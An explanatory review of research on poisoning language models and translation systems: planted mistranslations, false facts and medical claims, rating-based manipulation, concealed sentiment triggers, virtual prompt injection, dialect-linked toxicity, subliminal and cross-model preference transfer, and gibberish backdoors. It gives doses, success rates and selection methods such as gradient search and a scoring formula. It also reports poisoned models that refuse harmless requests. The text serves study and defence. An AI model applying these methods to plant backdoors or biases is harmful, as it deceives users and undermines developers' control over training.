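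The team then poisoned a much larger system, which they built to the design of the winner of a 2019 translation competition and trained on 29.6 million pairs. These included 6,356 correct translations of the word for "immigrants". The attack succeeded in 0.9% of tests with 512 poisoned pairs, 15.6% with 1,024, 53.0% with 2,048 and 87.3% with 4,096. It therefore succeeded slightly more than half the time when the poisoned pairs were only about 0.007% of the data (the paper's abstract gives 0.006%) and correct examples outnumbered them three to one.

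Ordinary quality checks would not have caught this. Developers score translation systems with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches human translations. The unpoisoned system scored 40.7 and the poisoned ones between 40.4 and 40.8. In the smaller experiments, the poison improved scores on sentences about immigrants, because it was good training material on that subject apart from one word.

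Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean text removed most of the effect of poisoning the first stage of training, and the attack's average success rate never exceeded 3%. This is less reassuring for language models, because the clean fine-tuning set was almost twice the size of the poisoned set, while a modern language model's fine-tuning data is a tiny fraction of its pretraining data. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data instead, 32 pairs changed the translation in nearly 80% of tests, even though the system they fine-tuned was the released competition winner.

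### Poison that another program translates first

Parallel data is scarce, so developers make more of it by back-translation. To improve a German-to-English system, they take ordinary English text, have another program translate it into German and train on the resulting pairs. An attacker can then poison the data by publishing only English text, but cannot control its German translation.

This makes the attack harder. Suppose a poisoned English sentence calls Albert Einstein "dopey". The other program will normally translate the insult into German too, so the system being trained will correctly learn that the German insult means "dopey". The attack works as intended only if the German translation omits the insult, so that the system learns to produce "dopey" from Einstein's name alone.

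Translation programs sometimes skip words, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Putting words into the system's mouth*. They ran candidate sentences through a translation program, kept those where the translation left out the added word, and used a language model to write more sentences around the same phrases. They compared 1,024 of these poison sentences with 1,024 unselected ones in a small system trained on 200,000 parallel pairs and 200,000 English sentences.

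| Planted phrase | Unselected sentences that lost the added word | Success with unselected sentences | Success with selected sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman Van Gogh" | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| "flat earth" | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The unselected poison did surprisingly well on the first three phrases. A translation system also learns which English phrases are common, and hundreds of repetitions taught it that these were. Only the selected poison worked for "Earth" and "flat", which were both frequent in the clean data.

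With a large training set, the attacker had to select sentences carefully. In a system trained on 5 million parallel pairs and 5 million English sentences, an attack with 1,024 unselected sentences succeeded 0.7% of the time. With the same number of selected sentences, the success rate reached 43%, even after the developer had given the clean parallel data eight times its normal weight. Choosing sentences with Google Translate instead of the developer's own back-translation program worked nearly as well, which makes this one of the better demonstrations of an attack with a surrogate model.

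Both translation attacks depend on an ordinary phrase that users type for their own reasons. In effect, the attacks change what that phrase means to the system.

### False facts in pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues studied poisoning that targets claims made by chatbots, whereas the earlier work targeted phrases in translation systems. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, using the published code for OLMo, an earlier family of models from the makers of Olmo 3. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and 0.1% of those 100 billion tokens were poison.

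For belief manipulation, the team chose 100 comparisons. Half compared competing products, and the team picked the favoured product at random. The other half were factual comparisons in which the poison always supported the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. A GPT model wrote 50 questions about each comparison, with an answer for either side. The team put 40 of each 50 questions into the training data with the planted answer and kept 10 for testing.

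The poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant. Chatbots mark each speaker's turns with special formatting that differs between models. The team assumed the attacker didn't know the target's format, so they used the formats of five other models.

After pretraining, Zhang and colleagues turned each model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on OpenAssistant and on the preferred answers from a safety dataset, and then applying a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO). None of this later data was poisoned, but the poisoned models still gave the planted answer the higher probability in more of the comparisons than clean models did. They describe the bias as consistent for both products and facts, and they saw no clear relationship between the size of the bias and the size of the model.

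For example, when asked whether Texas has a larger area than California, the 7-billion-weight model answered no and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Texas is more than one and a half times the size of California. The sample poison answers in the paper are single sentences without figures, so the model may well have made up the numbers to fit its answer.

The poison needs no trigger because it targets questions that ordinary users ask. The drawback for the attacker is that the false answers must compete with correct ones elsewhere in the training data. Many pages state the height of Everest, for example, whereas a made-up trigger string appears only in the poisoned examples.

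The dose was large. A budget of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million for each comparison if the team divided it evenly. That is about 25,000 tokens for each of a comparison's 40 questions. The exchanges were short, so each one must have appeared hundreds of times in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could place this much by editing Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of OLMo's data. They multiply that by the 6.5% of Wikipedia that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could poison, and get about 0.27%. The same calculation with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, 0.067%, gives roughly 0.004%. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses only for an attack that makes the model write gibberish, not for belief manipulation. In Graf and colleagues' later brand experiment, a model trained with a hundredth of the dose differed only slightly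 from a clean model after instruction tuning.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to fully trained models. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 51% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original OLMo model of that size. Poisoning may more easily override a fact that a model has learned only weakly. On the other hand, a full training run with the same share of poison would contain twenty times as much poisoned text.

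### False medical claims

Wrong answers about medicine could do more harm than wrong answers about geography. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. They found that even a small amount of this information could make models harmful.

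Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They divided medical concepts into ones they poisoned and ones they left alone as controls. In their supplement, they also report how often each concept appears. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. If the pattern from word embeddings and translation holds here, it should take less poison to plant a falsehood about a little-known drug than about strokes. Fewer readers would notice the falsehood about the drug.

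Most of the medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed abstracts and full-text papers. An outsider cannot easily add false papers there and would probably have to use web pages instead. But training does not automatically give a journal article more weight than a web page, so false pages could still affect a model's output on subjects that the literature seldom mentions.

### Facts planted through ratings

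The attacks described so far require the attacker to write training text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only send prompts to a chatbot and vote its answers up or down. Since the model writes every answer, the attacker has to get it to produce the falsehood before upvoting it.

Their solution is to ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, as if flipping a coin. The attacker then upvotes the false statement or downvotes the true one, whichever appears. An even chance works well because the attacker would have nothing to reward if the model almost never produced the falsehood, and training could hardly make the falsehood more probable if the prompt produced it every time. The attacker also includes the target question in the prompt, so that the model connects the rewarded answer with that question and not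 just with the coin flip.

One planted "fact" was the definition of a "wag", an animal that does not exist. This is about as close as research on chatbots comes to Schuster and colleagues' invented words. Other subjects included false financial news and insecure programming habits. The team ran most experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

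Hillel and colleagues first tested the most this kind of training could achieve by letting the attacker insert false answers directly. They trained the model on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93% of open questions, as judged by a GPT model. Its general ability hardly changed, with its score on a short knowledge test going from 63.2% to 62.9%. These percentages are an upper limit, not the success rate of an attacker who can only vote. For that weaker attacker, Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of interactions were enough to plant false claims about invented and real subjects.

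The experiment is good evidence that preference training can affect a model's knowledge, and not only its tone and manners as many people had assumed. It is weaker evidence about the risk to a commercial chatbot, because poison made up a tenth of the ratings. If a provider trained on a million ratings, 200 poisoned ones would be 0.02%, and the attack would work only if the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' findings as a reason to think the number might matter more, but those findings concern a different stage of training and a different kind of attack. Hundreds of prompts about coin flips would also look odd to anyone who examined the data.

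### Has the model changed its belief or learned a sentence?

A model that writes "Mont Blanc is taller than Everest" may only have memorised those words. For its belief to have changed, in the loose sense researchers use, the model should treat the claim as true however the question is phrased and rely on it when answering other questions. No single question can establish this, but a series can rule out simpler explanations. The table shows how the answers would differ in the Mont Blanc example.

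| Test | Example | Model that has learned to name Mont Blanc | Model whose belief has changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording as the poison | Which is taller, Mont Blanc or Everest? | Mont Blanc | Mont Blanc |
| Rephrased | Which summit is further above sea level, Everest's or Mont Blanc's? | Probably Mont Blanc | Mont Blanc |
| Reversed | Which is the lower of the two? | Mont Blanc | Everest |
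| Consequence | Which mountain range contains the highest peak on Earth? | The Himalayas | The Alps |

Poison that always gives the same name as the answer can teach a model to favour that name whenever both names appear, without teaching it anything about height. Rephrasing the question won't expose this, so a tester should also reverse it, for example by asking which is shorter instead of which is taller. The tester should ask an unpoisoned model the same questions, because small models get many facts wrong even without poisoning.

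Zhang and colleagues tested the models with rephrased questions but did not test consequences. The 10 test questions for each comparison did not appear in the poison, so the models had not simply memorised question and answer together. But the same GPT model wrote both the test questions and the 40 training questions, and the test compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so a preference for one name could explain much of the result. The Texas answer is somewhat better evidence, because the model answered "no" to a question and gave reasons, but it is one example that the team chose to show.

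Hillel and colleagues use open questions, which are more demanding because the model has to state the falsehood itself. They also report that models made false claims about wags in contexts very different from the ones used in the attack. Wags are an easy case, though, because nothing else the model has learned contradicts their existence. A model that accepts the claim about Mont Blanc still has everything it learned about the Himalayas, because the poison covers only one comparison. A model with a false belief about a familiar subject will therefore probably give the planted answer to some questions and the correct one to others.

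Wang and colleagues examined memorisation more directly by looking at attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes. With 64 poisoned sentences in the small dataset, the system relied on Einstein's name in the German text when it produced the insult. With 1,024, it wrote the first part of the phrase and then attended mainly to punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reciting a memorised phrase instead of translating. More poison can therefore make an attack more successful even as the model learns a shallower pattern.

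The difference affects who is harmed. Suppose an attacker plants the claim that a certain drug is safe during pregnancy. If the model has only learned the sentence, it will mislead people who ask whether the drug is safe. If it has absorbed the claim, it may also recommend the drug to a pregnant user who describes her symptoms and never mentions the drug, and she would have little reason to check.

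## How can poisoning change the sentiment of a model's answers?

Poisoning can change how a model classifies the sentiment of a text, or how favourably it writes about a subject. Suppose a phone maker uses a language model to sort customers' posts into praise and complaints. If poisoned data has trained the model to treat the phone's name as a sign of praise, the company will miss complaints. Poisoning may also cause a chatbot to give a slanted recommendation to a shopper who asks which phone to buy.

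Researchers can measure the first effect more easily, because the post either is a complaint or isn't.

### Poison that never names its target

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested both effects in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (NLP is natural language processing). Simple dirty-label poison contains the trigger, such as the title of a James Bond film, so a developer who notices the problem can search the training data for the title and delete the mislabelled reviews. To avoid this weakness, Wallace and colleagues made poison that shares no words with the trigger.

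Their program starts with a mislabelled review that contains the title and replaces its tokens one at a time. To choose a replacement, it simulates one step of training on the altered review and checks whether that step makes the model more likely to label negative sentences about the film as positive. It uses gradients to narrow the choice to 50 candidates for each position, then keeps the best one. It continues until none of the title's tokens remain. The resulting text is often ungrammatical, but nothing in it would make a reader think of James Bond.

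Wallace and colleagues trained several surrogate models from different random starting points, calculated the gradients on them, and then tested the poison on newly trained models. But the surrogates and the targets had the same architecture, and the team acknowledge that a real attack would require some knowledge of the victim's data and design.

To test sentiment classification, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 67,439 labelled examples from film reviews. They then took 100 negative sentences and made the title of the Bond film the subject of each. After training with 50 poison examples that contained the title, the model classified all 100 sentences as positive. With 50 poison examples that didn't contain it, the model classified 49 of the sentences as positive. Its accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

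For the writing test, the team fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, with negative statements about Apple's iPhone added. They then gave the model the words "Apple iPhone", had it write 100 continuations and judged the tone of each by hand. Even when the poison examples named the iPhone, it took about 50 of them before the model began to produce negative text. With 150 examples that didn't name the iPhone, nearly 20% of the continuations were negative.

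The poison therefore affected text generation less than sentiment classification. The two tests used different models and data, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. A plausible reason for the gap is that a sentiment classifier has only two possible answers, and a modest change in its weights can flip one to the other. To write a hostile sentence, a model has to produce a series of words that it would otherwise be unlikely to use.

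Wallace and colleagues also used the method to poison a translation system. With 150 poison examples in its training data, none containing "iced" or "hot", the system translated the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" in more than 40% of tests.

### Choosing poison with a formula

The gradient search requires too much computation for models with billions of weights. Wan and colleagues reduced the computation by working out which poison would most affect a very simple sentiment classifier, then using the same kind of poison on language models.

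The simple classifier counts how often each word or phrase occurs in a text, multiplies each count x by a weight w, and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p(positive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A phrase with a large positive weight pushes p towards 1. The attacker wants to give the trigger such a weight. When the classifier trains on a text labelled "positive", the weight of the trigger rises in proportion to

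x_T ÷ (1 + e^s) = x_T × (1 − p)

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text. The weight therefore rises most if the text repeats the trigger and the classifier would otherwise have called the text negative. This is the mathematical reason that dirty-label poison is stronger than clean-label poison.

Wan and colleagues turned these two properties into a score:

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive))

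Here count(x) is the number of times the trigger occurs in x, and p comes from a surrogate language model. Norm rescales each quantity so that its lowest value among the scored texts becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The attacker scores a large collection of texts that mention the trigger and plants those with the highest scores.

The table applies the formula to four sentences about James Bond that Wan and colleagues use as an illustration, treating the four as the whole collection. The last column shows how far each sentence would move the trigger's weight in the simple classifier if that classifier gave the same probabilities.

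| Sentence | Mentions of trigger | p(positive) | Norm(count) | Norm(p) | φ | x_T × (1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bland characters, but Bond saves the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| A puzzled question that names Bond three times | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| A classic story of love and loyalty | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 0.08 |
| The film has all the usual Bond elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

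For the first sentence, Norm(p) is (0.62 − 0.22) ÷ (0.92 − 0.22) ≈ 0.57, and φ is 0 − 0.57. Wan and colleagues normalise over a much larger collection, which changes the scores. But the sentence that names Bond three times would still rank first of the four under any such scaling, because it has both the most mentions and the lowest probability. The last column gives the same ranking, and by that measure the best sentence would move the trigger's weight about 29 times as far as the worst.

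To make clean-label poison, the attacker applies the score only to texts that really are positive, and mostly gets lukewarm praise. Dirty-label poison can use strongly negative texts instead.

### How far the effect spreads

Wan and colleagues tested the method on T5, an older Google model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on ten datasets with about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets concerned sentiment and the other half toxic comments. The team spread 20 to 400 poison examples across five of the datasets, then tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, including judging product reviews and detecting hate speech.

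Dirty-label poison caused the models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights to label negative texts as positive nearly 100% of the time when the texts mentioned James Bond, on average across the thirteen tasks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. The poison had therefore changed the connotations of the name in general, including in tasks that the attacker had not poisoned.

Clean-label poison was less effective. With 100 examples, it made the 3-billion-weight model give the wrong answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for dirty-label poison. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400. An attacker who has to get past human checkers can therefore still do considerable damage, but needs more examples.

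Wan and colleagues could poison a model so that even the phrase "this talentless actor" acted as a sign of praise. They also made "James Bond" a sign of hostility, with a success rate of 81%.

Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-weight one. The error rate changed little at 11 billion weights because it was already close to its maximum.

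The scoring formula mainly helps the effect spread to tasks that differ from the poisoned ones. On new toxicity tasks, 100 mislabelled texts chosen by score reached 70.7%, against 37.7% for 100 chosen at random. On new sentiment tasks, the random texts worked better, at 83.8% against 69.2%, so an attacker who cares only about reviews might do just as well without scoring.

The poison examples were few but made up a large share of the data, since 100 examples are about 2% of a training set of 5,000. All thirteen tasks required the model to pick a label. The team also poisoned tasks that require written answers, but they did so to make the output useless, so their results don't show whether a model would praise James Bond in its own words.

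### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied the opinions a model expresses in its writing. They trained the model to answer as if every question about a chosen subject came with a hidden instruction.

The attacker uses another language model to write the poisoned examples. The attacker sends it questions about a subject, such as Joe Biden, along with an instruction, such as "describe him negatively". The attacker then deletes the instruction and adds the questions and answers to the target model's training data.

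Yan and colleagues raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40% with 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. Wallace and colleagues' iPhone poison had only begun to work when it made up about the same proportion of the training data. Yan and colleagues used a much more capable model, which may have been better at extending the pattern from a few examples to new questions.

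Slanted answers can be fluent and relevant, so a user who asks about a politician and gets a critical reply has little reason to suspect tampering unless they know how the model answered before.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data in *Best-of-Venom* by adding pairs in which the answer marked as better mentioned a chosen subject in a chosen tone. Poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset were enough to make the trained model mention the subject in that tone.

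Poisoning 1% of the 250,000 preference pairs described for Olmo 3 would take 2,500 pairs, which is a lot for an attacker to add. Automated methods ranked those pairs, so an outsider would have had little opportunity to add any. The attack is more realistic against a developer who uses a public collection of preferences that strangers can contribute to.

*Spinning Language Models* (2022), by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, describes a related attack in which the attacker controls the training process, so it is not black-box. The attacker adds a second training goal. Whenever the trigger appears in the input, a separate sentiment classifier scores the model's output, and the classifier's gradients push the model towards the desired tone.

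A summarisation model trained in this way wrote favourable summaries of any text that mentioned a chosen name. Its summaries stayed on topic and scored about as well as before on standard measures. A poisoned model could therefore have a strong slant and still do well in ordinary tests.

### A dialect as the trigger

The trigger can also be the dialect a user writes in. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tried to make models hostile to people who write in African American Vernacular English. They used GPT-4o to generate prompts in the dialect and paired them with toxic answers based on ten racist stereotypes. They then fine-tuned several small models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset.

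The team then gave each model prompts in the dialect and the same prompts in Standard American English. A program called Detoxify scored the answers, with higher scores meaning more toxic language. The table shows the scores for two Llama 3.2 models from Meta, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples (approx.) | 1B, dialect | 1B, standard | 3B, dialect | 3B, standard |
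| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The largest doses usually had a clear effect. Two other models, from Mistral and Qwen, also became much more toxic towards dialect speakers in at least one of the two runs with 200 poisoned examples. But the size of the effect is hard to predict from either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. When the researchers added more ordinary data but kept the number of poisoned examples the same, the smaller Llama model's score nearly tripled, from 23.8 to 66.1, while the larger one's fell from 35.1 to 2.4.

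Abbas and colleagues suggest that model size interacts with other factors in complex ways. They report no repeated runs, so chance could also explain much of the variation, which weakens two of their conclusions. They argue that larger models are more susceptible, but the last row shows the opposite. They also describe the answers to standard English as largely unaffected. But in the smaller model, 200 examples among 4,000 multiplied the scores for both standard English and dialect prompts by about 40, although the dialect score remained twice as high.

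Toxicity scores can miss a politely worded stereotype, so the team also asked GPT-4o to look for stereotypes in the answers to dialect prompts. It found them in 72% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

The stereotypes found by this second measure may not come mainly from the poison. After the Qwen model was trained with only 4 poisoned examples, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of the model's answers. With 200, fifty times as many, the figure rose only to 38–42%. The rate for the unpoisoned Qwen model would settle the matter, but Abbas and colleagues don't list it.

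The poisoned Llama models also produced racial slurs when the researchers asked for offensive content, although these slurs were not in the poisoned examples. The unpoisoned versions had refused such requests. Training on hostile answers seems to have taught the models the stereotypes and also weakened their general safety training.

### Subliminal learning

In the attacks on written answers, anyone who reads the poisoned text can see its slant. Researchers later asked whether a model can pick up a preference from text that shows no sign of it.

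In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write strings of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student came to favour owls too, although the training data never mentioned them.

This probably happens because the teacher and the student started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student also picks up other traits. Consistent with this, the effect almost vanished when the student was a Qwen model and the teacher was GPT-4o. Needing shared starting weights also limits the attack, because an outsider would have to use a teacher built on the same base model as the target.

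### A preference that crosses model families

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed this limitation by replacing numbers with ordinary written answers. They told the teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target such as the United Kingdom, to let that love influence its answers, and to answer as briefly as possible.

The teacher then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. A program deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns connected with the target, such as "British" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment towards the target, and the team discarded any answer that scored above zero in any rating.

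The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Typical entries convert a temperature or define a technical term in a few words. In hindsight, a few contain faint hints of the teacher model's sentiment. For example, when asked to name two liquids, the teacher favorable to the United Kingdom answered with tea and rain.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on these datasets and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...", with the blank filled by "religion", "president", "historical leader" or "country". The table shows how often each model named the target.

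| Target | Teacher | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | Gemma-3 | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Ronald Reagan | Gemma-3 | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Ronald Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| Joseph Stalin | Gemma-3 | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Joseph Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
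| United Kingdom | Gemma-3 | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

As a control, the team trained the same students on concise answers from the same teachers, but without any instruction to love something. Those students named a target at most 2% of the time. Because the teachers and the concise style were the same, the increase must come from the instruction.

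The average success rate was 51% for data from Gemma-3 and 37% for data from GPT-4.1. The paper gives 51% as the average for all 32 combinations, but the individual results average 44%.

Gemma-3's data worked about as well on GPT-4.1 as on Gemma-3 itself, so the teacher and student don't need to share their starting weights. A shared origin may still help in some cases. With one exception, GPT-4.1's datasets succeeded at least 90% of the time on GPT-4.1 and at most 34% of the time on Gemma-3. The exception was the Stalin dataset, which had almost no effect on any student. Draganov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 refused to adopt an admiration for Stalin when it wrote the answers.

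Three more student models, each trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3, gave equally uneven results. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%, while Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%. Their clean controls never named either. An attacker can thus expect the method to work on many models but can't predict how well it will work on a particular one.

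The effect also depends on the target. In another experiment, the team tried to make Gemma-3 models favour one of 30 public figures, using 10,000 answers for each. In the largest model (27 billion weights), the share of answers naming the figure rose by 46 percentage points for Marie Curie and 48 for Nelson Mandela. Only ten of the 30 gained more than 10 points. Angela Merkel, George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained nothing in any of the three model sizes. Figures that a model already favoured tended to gain more, though this pattern was weaker in the largest model.

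### What the attacker has to supply

In the main experiments, every training example came from the teacher with the planted preference. This requires the attacker to provide the whole fine-tuning set, rather than add 52 examples to a dataset of 52,000. The attacker could, for example, publish a collection of concise answers for developers to download. Mixing in clean data weakened the effect.

The attack may also be easier to notice than the training data suggests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean answers from Gemma-3, but only 23–36% after training on poisoned ones. Gemma-3's own score fell from 43% to between 9% and 27%. The losses were smaller when the answers came from GPT-4.1. A developer who saw one of the larger drops would probably reject the dataset, even without knowing what was wrong with it.

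It is uncertain how the preference passes from one model to another. Draganov and colleagues propose that models from different companies learn similar associations in pretraining, so slight habits of wording can suggest the same target to all of them. In support, they found that the attack worked better with open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than 50% of the time with 5,000 open-ended prompts, but the rate stayed below 20% with 5,000 moderately open-ended ones.

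Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that students simply absorb whatever attitude the text suggests. The team produced openly devout text by adding a "steering vector", a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's output towards a theme, to a teacher's internal calculations. They didn't filter the text, and even an answer about visiting the zoo mentioned God's creation. Yet students trained on text of this kind named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time in most tests, and never more than 26%. If the idea were right, the open version should have worked better than the hidden one. The researchers call the result confusing.

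The method can change how a model describes itself as well as its preferences. After training on 5,000 answers from a teacher model that claimed to be superintelligent, Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to every question about whether it was smarter than people or other models, compared with 10% of them after clean training. The team also made a version with a trigger, in which student models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan.

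### Does a favourite reveal an attitude?

The *Phantom Transfer* results depend on what a model says when asked for its favourite, and the questions for the four main targets limited the answer to five words. People seldom ask a chatbot for its favourites and are more likely to ask what Reagan did about taxes or how Catholic and Protestant services differ. A model could name Reagan as its favourite president and still answer those questions exactly as it did before it was poisoned.

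Questions that require a single name as the answer also exaggerate small changes. Suppose a model rates Abraham Lincoln slightly above Reagan and nearly always answers with the higher-rated name. A small change in these ratings could raise Reagan's share of answers from almost 0% to almost 100%. Yan and colleagues' figure of 40% is lower than many in the table, but it may represent a larger effect on users because it was measured on answers to questions about the subject itself.

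Draganov and colleagues checked that their student models weren't just repeating the target's name by asking for least favourites, as in the Mont Blanc example. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader 36% of the time after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but never after training on the pro-Stalin answers. This is reasonable evidence that the poisoning changed the model's sentiment towards Stalin.

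But the pro-Reagan students showed little sign of that attitude in a separate test with longer conversations. An automated system questioned them and rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether they expressed unusually positive sentiment towards anyone or anything. An unpoisoned model scored 1.0. Most of the poisoned ones scored between 1.0 and 1.2, and the highest score was 2.2, for Gemma-3 when the system was instructed to look for favouritism. The system wasn't told that Reagan was the target, so it may not have raised the subjects on which the slant would appear.

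A more direct test would be to ask poisoned and clean models the same ordinary questions about Reagan's presidency and have people rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Some questions should invite praise and others should be about his failures, because a slanted model might leave out the failures without praising him.

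## How can poisoning make a model's output worse?

Poisoning can make a model less useful without teaching it false information or a slant. A poisoned model may write gibberish, answer with a single character, keep writing until it reaches its length limit, or politely refuse harmless requests. Most experiments use a trigger to activate these behaviors.

### Gibberish after a trigger

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a separate set of models for this attack, in the same five sizes and on the same amount of text as in their false-belief experiments. The poison consisted of short conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with a different string of random characters each time, so that the model could not simply memorise one.

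In ordinary text, a few possible next tokens are much more likely than the rest, and training rewards the model for favouring them. In the poisoned examples, the replies after the trigger are random, so no token is more likely than another. The model therefore learns to spread its probability over a huge number of tokens after the trigger, and its output is likely to be nonsense. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, no clean text counteracts this.

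The team then post-trained the models on clean data and tested them on ordinary instructions with the trigger added. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, up to 100% of the answers were gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than an unpoisoned model.

To find the smallest share of poisoned tokens that worked, Zhang and colleagues pretrained more models with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the tokens poisoned. Poisoning 0.01% did about as much damage as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens out of 100 billion. They call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still behaves measurably differently from a clean one after post-training, so an attack can persist at 0.001% without making every answer gibberish.

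Another attack by Zhang and colleagues damaged the output by accident. They tried to plant a trigger that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Ordinary safety training prevented this, but the model's answers often became incoherent when the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the more complex behaviour.

### 250 documents

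Souly and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack on a larger scale in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Researchers call this ratio "Chinchilla-optimal" because a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that it makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double this amount of text, making eight combinations of model and dataset.

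Each combination received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team ran every version three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run.

8 combinations × 3 doses × 3 seeds = 72 models

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was for the four main models.

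| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Roughly one token in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

To test a model, the team gave it the openings of 300 texts it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success.

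The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on every model and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after they had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 documents.

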